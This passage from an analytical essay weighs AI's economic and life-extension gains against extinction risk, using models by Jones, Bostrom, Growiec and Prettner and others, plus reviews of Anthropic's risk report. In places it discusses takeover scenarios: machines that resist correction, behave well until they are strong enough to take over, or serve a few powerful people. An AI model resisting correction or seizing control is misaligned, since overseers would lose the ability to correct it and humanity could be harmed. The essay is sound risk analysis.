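$$\frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)}=\frac{g}{\delta}$$

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured as a multiple of yearly consumption. People should therefore run the AI until that value equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of extinction.

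With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the right side is 10. The value of a year of life starts at 6, so it is worth switching the AI on. A year of use adds 10% to consumption in every later year, while a 1% chance of losing those years is as bad as a 6% cut in consumption. As people get richer, an extra year of life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption, and eventually the expected loss from the risk equals the gain from growth.

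How soon this happens depends on γ. If γ is 1, the value of a year of life is $6+\ln c$, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen 55-fold. If γ is 2, the value is $7c-1$, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%.

| γ | Years of use | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

At a yearly risk of 2%, people should never switch the AI on, for any of these values of γ. The growth is still worth 10%, but the risk is now equivalent to a loss of 12%. With a γ of 1, doubling the yearly risk changes the best plan from forty years of use to none.

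The starting value of 6 matters just as much. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, updates consumption to $56,000 per person. With the same $10 million, a year of life is then worth about 4.5 times consumption. At that value and a γ of 1, people facing a 2% yearly risk should run the AI for about five years and accept a total risk of about 10%, whereas at a value of 6 they should not run it at all.

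The first model also assumes that growth stops when the AI does, which overstates the loss from switching it off. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an online post that extends the paper, Tom Houlden assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year without AI. With γ just above 1 and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the best length of time to use the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk falls from about 31% to about 14%. Houlden finds that ordinary growth usually makes less difference when γ is higher.

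### Taking the whole risk at once

Jones's second model is closer to the sample proposal. People either adopt the AI permanently or never adopt it, and adopting it carries a one-time risk that everyone dies. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and mortality is 1% a year. The *extinction-risk cutoff* is the highest chance of extinction at which adopting the AI still gives higher expected welfare than never adopting it.

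For a γ of 2, the total welfare of a future in which people survive is

$$U=\frac{7}{r}-\frac{1}{r+g}$$

where $g$ is the growth rate and $r$ is the rate at which later years lose weight. Jones sets $r$ at 2%, half of it for mortality and half for impatience. Without AI, the formula gives $350-25=325$. With 10% growth, it gives about 342. Adopting the AI is worthwhile only if the chance of survival times 342 is more than 325, so the cutoff is 4.9%.

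| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption adds little, because welfare at any moment has a ceiling of 7. Someone who had infinite consumption from the first day would stay at that ceiling forever, for a total welfare of 350, and ordinary growth already achieves 325 of that. The machines can add at most 25, which is 7.1% of 350, so no amount of wealth can justify a larger risk of extinction. When γ is 3, people are even closer to their ceiling, and the limit is 2.6%.

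With a γ of 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is a good reason not to rely on such a low γ when considering enormous wealth. But a higher γ implies a fixed ceiling, which is questionable too. Houlden cites Philip Trammell's point that the ceiling may rise as people invent new products. For example, a medieval king with unlimited gold could not buy antibiotics. If machines kept inventing things that important, assuming a fixed ceiling would undervalue their contribution, and the true cutoffs would be higher.

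Longer life has a much larger effect because extra years don't lose value as quickly as extra consumption does. Halving mortality lowers $r$ from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the discounted number of years ahead from 50 to about 67. This gain of a third would alone justify a risk of about 25%. Jones writes that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Someone who may die of cancer or in a catastrophe caused by machines cares about the total chance of dying.

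### The sample proposal

The sample proposal uses Jones's figures for growth and mortality and carries a one-time extinction risk of 10%. If mortality doesn't change, the proposal passes when γ is about 1 (a cutoff of 35%) and fails when γ is 2 (4.9%) or 3 (1.9%). If mortality halves, the proposal passes for all three values of γ.

When mortality doesn't change, the conclusion reverses at a γ of about 1.5, where the same formulas give a cutoff of 10.3%. A γ of 1.5 is well within the range economists consider realistic, so someone who accepts every other number in the example could reasonably reach either conclusion.

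The version with halved mortality passes by a wide margin, but nearly all of that margin comes from medicine. With a γ of 2, halving mortality while leaving growth at 2% would justify a risk of extinction of up to 25.8%, and raising growth to 10% as well increases that only to 29%. If people would get the same medicine without the machines, the cutoff falls to 4.3% and the proposal fails.

The most plausible way to get that medicine without replacement is AI under human direction, which the second section assumed would bring 6% growth at a 1% risk of extinction. Here are the expected welfare totals when γ is 2:

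| Option | Mortality unchanged | Mortality halved |
|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 325 | 438 |
| AI under human direction | 334 | 449 |
| Sample proposal | 308 | 412 |

The sample proposal ranks last in both columns. It would rank first only if it produced the medical advances and the alternatives did not. A defender of replacement therefore needs evidence that machines would cure diseases *only* if they also took over nearly all work. That might be true if human supervision slowed research badly, but none of Jones's calculations cover that possibility.

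With a γ of 1, the proposal is better than AI under human direction even when both halve mortality. Someone who values extra wealth that much will accept an additional 9 percentage points of extinction risk for incomes to grow at 10% instead of 6%.

### Where the method breaks down

Jones's social planner gives everybody average consumption, but the risk people should accept depends on their income. In the first model with a γ of 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 times their consumption to someone who consumes half the average, and they would run the AI at a 2% yearly risk. To someone who consumes twice the average, a year of life is worth 13 times their consumption, and they should refuse even at 1%. Jones concludes that the poor would be more willing than the rich to accept the risk.

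That conclusion assumes that the poor would share in the growth. A household that lives on wages might get none of it, as the forecasts in the third section showed. If its income stayed flat instead of growing by 2% a year, its welfare total at a γ of 2 would be 300 instead of 325, and it should reject the proposal even with no risk of extinction. If its income stayed flat but it got the medicine that halved mortality, the total would be 400, and it should accept a risk of up to about 19%. The people who would gain most from machine wealth may therefore be the least likely to receive it, and access to health care could matter more to them than dividends.

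Someone who takes a dangerous job for higher pay may not accept a 10% chance of death for any amount of money (see the second section). Jones's utility function allows for this when γ is above 1, but the estimate that sets the function's scale still comes from small risks. Nobody has observed how people choose when the risk is large and everyone shares it.

In these models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of a random 10% of people, because they count only each person's risk of dying, which is the same in both cases. But after the second disaster, nine-tenths of humanity would survive to mourn, rebuild and have children. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and that counting it as worse would lower the cutoffs.

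Suppose the end of the species counts as an additional loss equal to all the welfare in the baseline. With a γ of 2, the cutoff falls from 4.9% to 2.5% if mortality doesn't change, and from 29% to 17% if mortality halves. The sample proposal would still pass with the medicine and fail without it, so this objection changes the result only for someone who gives extinction a much larger extra weight.

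Jones's planner counts people born later, and the 1% in the formula is the planner's impatience minus the birth rate. The same formula could also describe a single living person with an impatience of 1%, so a reader can't tell from the cutoff whether it counts future people.

The difference becomes important when the planner gives more weight to the future. Jones lowers the 1% to −0.45% and supposes that consumption becomes infinite. With a γ of 2 and unchanged mortality, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% because there is more future to lose. But if mortality halves, the cutoff rises to 91%. With longer lives and an unchanged birth rate, the population grows faster forever, and the extra people outweigh an almost certain extinction.

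Jones checks this with a simpler case in which the same number of people are born each year and the planner doesn't discount the future. If people live twice as long, there are eventually twice as many people alive, and the planner should accept a risk of up to 50%. But this assumes that the world has room for twice as many people. If land or policy limited the population, longer lives would mean fewer births, and the total number of years lived would not rise. The large cutoffs for a planner who cares about the distant future therefore come from adding people, which is a different benefit from giving existing people longer lives.

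Jones sets welfare after human extinction at zero, so any machines that survive have no value in the calculation. If happy machines survived and their welfare was worth half the human baseline, the 4.9% cutoff would rise to 9.3%. The cutoff would fall if the machines suffered.

### Why another model tolerates far less risk

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner use a similar utility function in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They assume that growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year, and they discount later welfare by 3% a year. Their planner should accept a risk of immediate extinction of up to 45% if γ is 1, but only 0.28% if γ is 1.5. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 0.0028%, but its table lists a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) With the same γ of 1.5 but much slower machine growth, Jones's formulas gave a cutoff of 10.3%.

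The gap comes almost entirely from the value of being alive in each model. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the subsistence level, at which they treat life as no better than death. Their results fit a starting level of about 47,000 times subsistence. At a γ of 1.5, people today would already be within half a percent of the maximum possible utility, so growth could add almost nothing.

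It also implies that a year of life is worth more than 400 times yearly consumption, or about $17 million for an average American. That is hard to reconcile with how people treat ordinary risks, since hardly anyone who valued their life so highly would drive a car for pleasure. If a year of life is worth six times yearly consumption, as Jones assumes, Growiec and Prettner's figures for growth and discounting give a cutoff of about 16%. Their general finding that people with a γ above 1 should tolerate much less risk agrees with Jones's, but their figure of 0.28% is much less reliable.

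Growiec and Prettner are more useful when they drop the assumption that the danger comes all at once. Machines that begin with good goals could cause extinction much later, for example if people learned that those goals were mistaken and the machines resisted correction. So an initial period without disaster would not show that the risk had passed.

With a γ of 1.5, the planner should accept even *certain* extinction if it came at least 196 years after a machine takeover. At a discount rate of 3%, welfare that far away has 0.28% of the weight of welfare today, so certain extinction at that point counts the same as a 0.28% risk now. People who would be alive in two centuries could fairly object, because the planner considers the risk small only by discounting their lives almost to nothing.

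Growiec and Prettner also consider a danger that mounts as the economy grows, such as pollution or weapons. Faster growth then brings both wealth and risk sooner. Even if the yearly risk levels off, their planner should tolerate a maximum of only about 0.009% a year when γ is 1.5. This figure depends on the same extreme value of life, but the link between growth and risk does not. Jones models a one-time risk, which leaves out that link.

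### Paying to make the gamble safer

People may be able to reduce the risk before they take it. Houlden calculates the effects of a six-month pause when AI would bring 30% growth at a 1% yearly risk, assuming that safety research during the pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. For planners with a low γ, the pause can raise the value of the future by as much as 3.27% if they discount little or if the pause achieves the larger reduction. In his other cases, the pause does slightly more harm than good because it delays growth.

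The most cautious planners gain least from a lower yearly risk because they would run the AI only briefly anyway. Someone with a γ near 1 would run it for decades and benefit from the reduction every year.

Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, and originally found that cautious planners should not pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code, which had stopped at a locally best answer and missed better ones. With the corrected code, some pause is worthwhile in cases where he had originally found none. His earlier conclusion that a pause is justified only with a low γ or a low discount rate therefore no longer holds.

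Spending money is another way to reduce the risk. Jones assumes that people will develop advanced AI and asks how much they should spend on making it safe. If the average American's life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's output per person. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

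The right amount to spend also depends on how much spending can reduce the risk. In Jones's main example, the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending can eliminate at most half of it. Spending a whole year's output would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. With a γ of 2, people should spend 15.8% of output every year for the ten years, which would bring the risk down to 0.67%. This calculation counts only people already alive. If people also give some weight to a future generation as large as the present one, they should spend 29.5%.

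Jones then ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs. Spending nothing is best when the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. It would be best in the main example if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

The average of 8.1% is only as reliable as the ranges Jones chose for the simulations. He had no data on how much danger a billion dollars of safety research removes, so he let the amount vary from almost none of it to almost all of it. The results are a strong argument for finding out whether such spending works. In slides from August 2025, Jones concludes more modestly that spending a third of 1% of US output, or about $100 billion, is easy to justify.

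Spending on safety research could also change whether the sample proposal passes. With a γ of 2 and no change in mortality, the proposal fails because its 10% risk exceeds the cutoff of 4.9%. If spending can eliminate at most half the risk, as in Jones's main example, even an unlimited amount would only lower it to 5%, still just above the cutoff. The proposal would pass if the research could cut the risk by 60%, to 4%, at a modest cost.

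### How weakly the risk is known

Jones chose yearly risks of 1% and 2% for the first model and describes these figures as "completely made up". The second model calculates a cutoff for the risk instead, but an appraiser still needs an estimate of the actual risk to compare with it.

Expert opinion is one possible source of risk estimates. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. With a γ of 2 and unchanged mortality, both figures exceed the cutoff of 4.9%, though 5% only barely does. Individual estimates go much higher and much lower. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports an estimate from a researcher at a leading AI company.

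These estimates often answer a different question from the one an appraiser has to ask. Growiec and Prettner break the chance of an AI catastrophe into steps. Machines that can do all valuable work have to arrive, and then take over the main decisions. After that, either their goals are wrong from the start, or the goals go wrong later and nobody can correct them. If each of these four things has a 50% chance, the overall risk is

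$$0.5^3+0.5^4\approx 19\%$$

But this total includes a 50% chance that such machines never arrive. Anyone deciding whether to build them needs to know the risk *if they are built*, which is 37.5% on the same assumptions. A forecaster may give a low figure because they think the machines would be safe or because they think nobody will manage to build them, and only the first belief is a reason to build them.

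Another way to estimate the risk is to study existing systems instead of asking for opinions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the dangers of the company's own models at length, but it grades them in words, which can't be compared with a cutoff. For example, it describes the expected harm from known misalignment as "low", and severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice as "very unlikely". One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 3% and another 0.1%, and for someone with a γ of 3 and a cutoff of 1.9%, those lead to opposite decisions.

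Three researchers at the evaluator METR examined that argument in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

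This reassurance doesn't apply to the sample proposal. Machines that do nearly all human work would no longer have the limits that made the July models safe, so the safety of those models is weak evidence about whether more capable machines would cause a catastrophe.

Reviews of a separate danger, that AI will speed up its own development, support the same conclusion. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that this risk was very low. In November, after much greater access to the company's data, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

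If people must decide now or never, expected welfare depends only on the average risk, so an appraiser should treat a risk that is equally likely to be 1% or 19% as 10%. Uncertainty matters, though, if people can learn more before they decide. With a γ of 2 and unchanged mortality, the sample proposal fails at 10%. If people could first learn from research which figure was right, they could go ahead at 1% and refuse at 19%, and their expected welfare would rise from 325 to about 332, minus any welfare lost by waiting.

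If the machines halved mortality, the same discovery would be worth nothing, because people should go ahead either way, since the 29% cutoff is higher than both figures. They would still gain from research that made the machines safer, but each year it took would mean more deaths from disease.

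## Counting longer lives and choosing when to go ahead

In Jones's model, halving mortality justified far more risk than greater wealth usually could. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves income aside and counts years of life. Some critics of AI have compared developing it to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks heart surgery is a better comparison, because a patient who declines surgery still dies of heart disease, whereas someone who declines to play roulette is safe. He writes that one could say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone now alive will otherwise die within a few decades.

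His paper evaluates superintelligence that serves people. If the launch goes well, the machines cure diseases and reverse ageing, and everyone gets the treatment. Machines that treated only their owners, or did nothing for human health, would bring the risk without the benefit. The argument therefore supports economic or political replacement only if people still receive the medicine afterwards and could not have got it while keeping their jobs and authority. It does not support biological replacement, because nobody alive today would remain to enjoy the extra years, except perhaps as an upload.

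### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years, since world life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he supposes that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If $x$ is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

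$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any $x$ below about 97%.

If the machines meant people could expect only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%. The high figure therefore requires some chance of defeating ageing, but not certainty. With a one-in-ten chance of 1,400 years and a nine-in-ten chance of 60, the average is 194 years and the limit is still 79%.

The sample proposal passes this test easily when mortality halves. Life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200, so the limit is 50%, which is above the proposal's 10% risk. Jones's limit for the same case was lower, at 29% with a γ of 2, mainly because he gives later years less weight.

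### Waiting for safer machines

People could also delay the launch to do more safety research, but some of them would die in the meantime. Whether to wait depends on how many deaths a given improvement in safety is worth.

Suppose one person in 40 dies each year, which matches a life expectancy of 40 years. If the launch is delayed by five years, about 12% of people die before it happens. If research during those years cuts the risk of a failed launch from 10% to 5%, the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch falls from 90% to 84%, so people should launch now. Even if the research removed the risk entirely, that chance would be 88%, still below 90%. But if the research cuts the risk from 30% to 10%, the chance rises from 70% to 79%, and people should wait.

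Bostrom turns this into a formula. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and $m_1$ the rate afterwards (1/1400). Research lowers the risk continuously at a rate $r$, from $p_0$ today to $p_0e^{-rt}$ after $t$ years. Life expectancy with a launch at time $t$ is

$$\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

The first term is the time people live while waiting, and the second is the time they can expect after the launch. The total is highest when the risk has fallen to

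$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, $p^*$ is about 19%. People facing a smaller risk than that should launch immediately, and people facing a larger one should wait until it has fallen to 19%. These are the best waiting times for several starting risks:

| Yearly cut in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
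| 1% | none | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years where the table above has 31. A reader who reran the calculation found the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.)

Long waits are best when the risk is high and research progresses at a steady, moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting is pointless unless the risk is extreme, and if it is very fast, it finishes too soon to need a long wait.

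However, the death rate in this model is too high for short waits. Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. He gets 2.5% by assuming that people are equally likely to die each year at any age. About 4% of people now alive would die within five years, not the 12% his rate implies.

That reverses the first result in the example. If the risk falls from 10% to 5% over five years, waiting raises the average chance of living to see a successful launch from 90% to 91%. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, an immediate launch is best only when the risk is below about 6%, not 19%. The correction matters less for waits of several decades, because people who are young now will have grown old by then. But Bostrom's shortest waits, and many of his recommendations to launch at once, depend on overstating how many people would die during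 a short delay.

The sample proposal has a death rate of 1% a year and a much shorter life expectancy of 200 years if it succeeds. With those numbers, waiting is worthwhile if research cuts the 10% risk by more than about 4% a year. The ten-year delay in the second section, which halved the risk, gives a life expectancy of 181 years, compared with 180 for starting immediately. The case for starting immediately is therefore much weaker than the case for starting at all.

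### What lengthens or shortens the wait

Bostrom then adds considerations one at a time. The table below shows their effect when research cuts the risk by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The waits are Bostrom's, and the limits follow from his formulas.

| Assumption added | Highest risk at which now beats never | Best wait at 20% risk | Best wait at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
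| None, all years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after the launch | 72% | none | 6.7 years |
| Extra years lose value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it greatly reduces the value of the extra years, while the risk of dying at launch is still immediate. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life has the same present value as about 33 undiscounted years, and an expected 40 years has the value of 18. This cuts the limit by more than half, so anyone who quotes 97% is assuming that people today value a year of life in the thirtieth century as much as next year.

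If life would be better after the launch, people should wait less time before launching, but only up to a point, because they should still try to improve their chance of reaching that life. With a 3% discount rate and research that cuts the risk by 10% a year, they should delay the launch whenever the risk is above 34%, even if life afterward would be infinitely good. A large enough improvement also reverses the effect of discounting, which then favors an earlier launch because impatient people want the better life sooner.

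Counting each extra year of life as worth less than the last lengthens the wait again. Bostrom applies the utility formula to total years of life instead of consumption, with a γ of 0.26 taken from studies in health economics. This does not conflict with Jones's values of 1 to 3, which measured how fast extra consumption loses value.

But a γ of 0.26 implies a very high tolerance for risk. Someone with that γ would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death in return for doubling the rest of their life. Bostrom himself thinks few people would take such a bet at 50%, and many would probably refuse it at 40% too. The studies also concern ordinary lifespans, so nobody knows whether their results apply to a life of 1,400 years. With a γ of 0.8, the limit in the last row of the table falls from 61% to 23%.

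Some people think that a life is complete at about seventy and that further years add little. On that view, it would make sense to wait considerably longer, because most of the extra years the machines could provide would be of little value, and going ahead would risk the years the young most need. Bostrom replies that people dislike old age because of illness and loneliness, which the machines are supposed to cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but weak evidence about the value of a tenth century of life.

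Giving *priority to the worst off*, such as people who are old, sick or poor, shortens the wait, because they generally have less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one. Suppose an 80-year-old has a 10% chance of dying each year, and a five-year delay would cut the risk that the launch fails from 10% to 5%. The delay lowers her chance of living to see a successful launch from 90% to 56%. It raises a healthy 20-year-old's chance from 90% to 95%, a conflict that an average over the whole population would hide.

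The argument about poverty is less secure than the one about age because, like Jones's similar conclusion, it assumes that poor people would share in the benefits. A household that can't afford the treatment gains nothing from an early launch.

### A pause after the machines exist

In the scenarios so far, the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks research would speed up once developers had built the dangerous system but not yet released it, because they could examine it and use it to help with the work. In one scenario the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the next five years, and 2% after that.

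If the risk is 20% when the system is ready, it falls to 14% in under four months and to about 10.5% after 1.3 years. Waiting another year would lower it by only about half a percentage point, so launching after 1.3 years is best. The best pause lasts less than four months if the initial risk is 5%, and just over six years if it is 80% or more.

In several scenarios, it is best to build the system faster than developers otherwise would and then pause. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on a burst of safety progress once the system exists, which he assumes rather than measures. If safety research went no faster on the finished system than before it was built, hurrying would only leave less time to make it safe.

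The plan also requires someone who can pause. Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so it would need an agreement with its competitors to stop for 1.3 years without being overtaken. Rushing to build the system first might make such an agreement harder to reach.

He lists many ways in which a pause could do harm:

- Development could move to less careful countries or to the military.
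- Computing power could accumulate during the pause and make progress more abrupt afterwards.
- A pause that came too early could make people less willing to stop again when it mattered.
- A temporary halt could become permanent because whoever was in charge always found a reason to wait a little longer.

These dangers are plausible, but he does not estimate how likely they are. They are better reasons to design a pause carefully, with a fixed end date and inspections, than to reject one.

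*Safety tests* can lengthen or shorten the wait. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe fails a test 20% of the time. Suppose a system is equally likely to carry a risk of 1% or 50%, which averages 25.5%. If it passes one test, the average falls to 17%. If it fails, the average rises to 49%. People can launch sooner after a series of passes and keep working after failures. In one of his scenarios, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, testing brings the launch forward by two years and raises the risk slightly. People are better off with testing in both scenarios, but by less than 4%.

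Better medicine before the launch would justify a longer wait, because fewer people would die during it. If the system already existed and carried a 50% risk, giving everyone the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds would raise the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 with a discount rate of 1.5%. Bostrom doubts that such medicine would arrive in time, because new treatments need long clinical trials. A reader of the online version objected that Bostrom models safety research in detail but never estimates the chance of long life without superintelligence. The objection is strong because AI under human direction might supply much of the same medicine, and the surgery comparison holds only if the patient has no good alternative to the operation.

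### Misuse, children and later generations

The 97% figure is easy to quote without its assumptions. Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, commented on the online version of Bostrom's paper that people would use it as a vague argument for speed, then defend it as a correct calculation when challenged. Bostrom replied that this was plausible and that he was no good at staying "on message". He writes in the paper that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

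The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction to people now alive "a kind of deniability clause". If critics call the conclusions reckless, he argues, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström holds him responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving the effects on later generations for another paper, which he may never write. Philosophers often explore a view without endorsing it, and Bostrom says that he doesn't endorse this one as the whole truth. His conclusion repeats the restriction in the same paragraph that calls surgery the appropriate analogy, though a policymaker could still remember only the analogy.

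One of Bostrom's footnotes shows why 97% is a poor guide to policy. The risk can also represent the expected fraction of humanity that dies, as it does in Jones's models. Killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would then also pass the test, yet hardly anyone would call that a good investment. The calculation doesn't distinguish between murdering people and running a risk, although the two are different. At a 97% risk, going ahead stops raising average life expectancy, but other considerations could make a much smaller risk unacceptable.

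Kulveit also objected that people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They want their children to be happy and the world to go on, and they want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replies that the effects of caring about family roughly cancel out, since a grandmother might accept a delay for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want to hurry for hers. On understanding the world, he suggests that AI could explain things better than anyone does now.

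Bostrom's reply about families works only for relatives who are already alive. It does not address the concerns of someone who cares about great-grandchildren not yet born, or who would hate humanity to end. Bostrom concedes that people have such wishes but says they belong in a separate analysis, which he has put off. Häggström, who cares about future generations, objects that the paper therefore ignores what he wants. He also guesses that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand years of life. He offers no survey to support this, and people might answer differently if they were seriously ill.

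A reader of the online version tested how much a little concern for later generations would matter by supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make the launch safer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. Every wait in Bostrom's basic table grows by at least four years. The reader called his method crude, and it assumes that research keeps making progress throughout the wait. But the test shows that Bostrom's short waits depend on people giving up almost nothing for their descendants.

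For someone who cares mainly about the survival of the species, the danger of waiting is that something else wipes out humanity first, not that people die in the meantime. Suppose that other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, roughly what Ord's estimate in the second section implies. If research cuts the AI risk by a tenth each year, it should then continue until that risk is below 1%. Starting from 10%, this takes about 22 years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that a risk of a few percent could still be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. That last finding is worrying if the people who decide when to launch are old, ill or selfish.

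In Bostrom's model, a launch ends either in long, good lives or in immediate death. The model also leaves out a third outcome that some readers feared, in which machines obey a few powerful people and everyone else lives in servitude. Long life would make that outcome worse. A 45% chance of 1,400 good years and a 45% chance of 1,400 equally bad ones cancel out, so people would do better to keep the 40 years they have. The model therefore needs an estimate of how likely people are to survive and keep their rights.

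Häggström also wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention this. Bostrom answers a similar complaint by saying that a calculation can help whoever decides, just as a surgeon's figures help a patient. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle the question of consent.

### Harm that nobody can undo

In Bostrom's model, people wait because research makes the machines safer. They may also have reason to wait because they will know more later, even if the machines stay the same. This reason is strongest when a mistake would be permanent.

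In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be harmful. Different sectors can adopt it at different times, and society learns about the dangers over time. A sector that has switched may find it hard to switch back. They find that society should adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and then faster as people gain confidence in it.

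They also find that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more *slowly*, if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power. A hospital system that doubles in power every year would treat more patients, but it would also do more harm if it proved dangerous after every hospital had come to depend on it. This weakens a common argument for hurrying, that rapid progress means losing more with each year of delay.

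Private companies would adopt such a technology too fast because they don't bear all the damage it does. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively suggest a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors. A government could, for example, let machines run warehouses for several years before letting them run power stations.

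Their model concerns dangers such as misuse, which society survives and can learn from. Gradual adoption would help much less against a one-time risk of extinction, because no one would be left to learn from the first failure. It would still help if dangerous machines gave some warning, perhaps by disobeying orders in a warehouse before they controlled anything vital. But if machines behaved well until they were powerful enough to take over, years of safe operation in warehouses would be weak evidence that they were safe.

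Waiting is also less useful if people can discover a technology's faults only by using it. Faster adoption might then reveal the harm sooner, and could be the better policy as long as people could still withdraw the technology. The threat of regulation can also discourage innovation. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after the law seemed likely to hold more companies liable for faulty products. These are good arguments for trying out machines that people can switch off, but they don't apply to a handover that people could never reverse.

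An example shows the value of keeping the choice open. The system is again equally likely to have a 1% or a 19% risk of causing extinction, and two years of testing would reveal which. If the risk is 19%, three more years of work would cut it to 5%. About 0.8% of people die each year, as they do now.

| Plan | Average chance of living to see a successful launch |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 90% |
| Wait five years whatever the tests show | 93% |
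| Test for two years, then launch or keep working | 94% |

Testing first is best because people wait the full five years only if they need to. With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, the same plan would give 89%, and launching now would be slightly better. So the choice depends on how many people would die during the tests and how much the tests could reveal.

The value of testing also depends on whether anyone would act on a bad result. If a company has already promised the launch to its investors, or expects a competitor to go first, it may release the system even if the tests show a risk of 19%. The two-year delay for testing would then lead to deaths without making anyone safer.

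## Counting the welfare of the machines

Jones and Bostrom both stop counting when the last human dies. If machines have standing, their welfare counts whether the gamble fails or succeeds.

In the sample proposal with a γ of 2 and unchanged mortality, Jones's formulas gave a welfare total of 325 without advanced AI and 342 with it, so the extinction-risk cutoff was 4.9%. Let $M$ be the total welfare of the machines in the same units, and $x$ the risk of extinction. If the machines exist whether or not humans survive, people should go ahead when

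$$(1-x)\times 342 + M > 325$$

| Machine welfare, as a share of the human baseline | Cutoff if machines count only after human extinction | Cutoff if machines count either way |
|---|---|---|
| −50% (they suffer) | 3.3% | reject even with no risk |
| 0 (they feel nothing) | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 52% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

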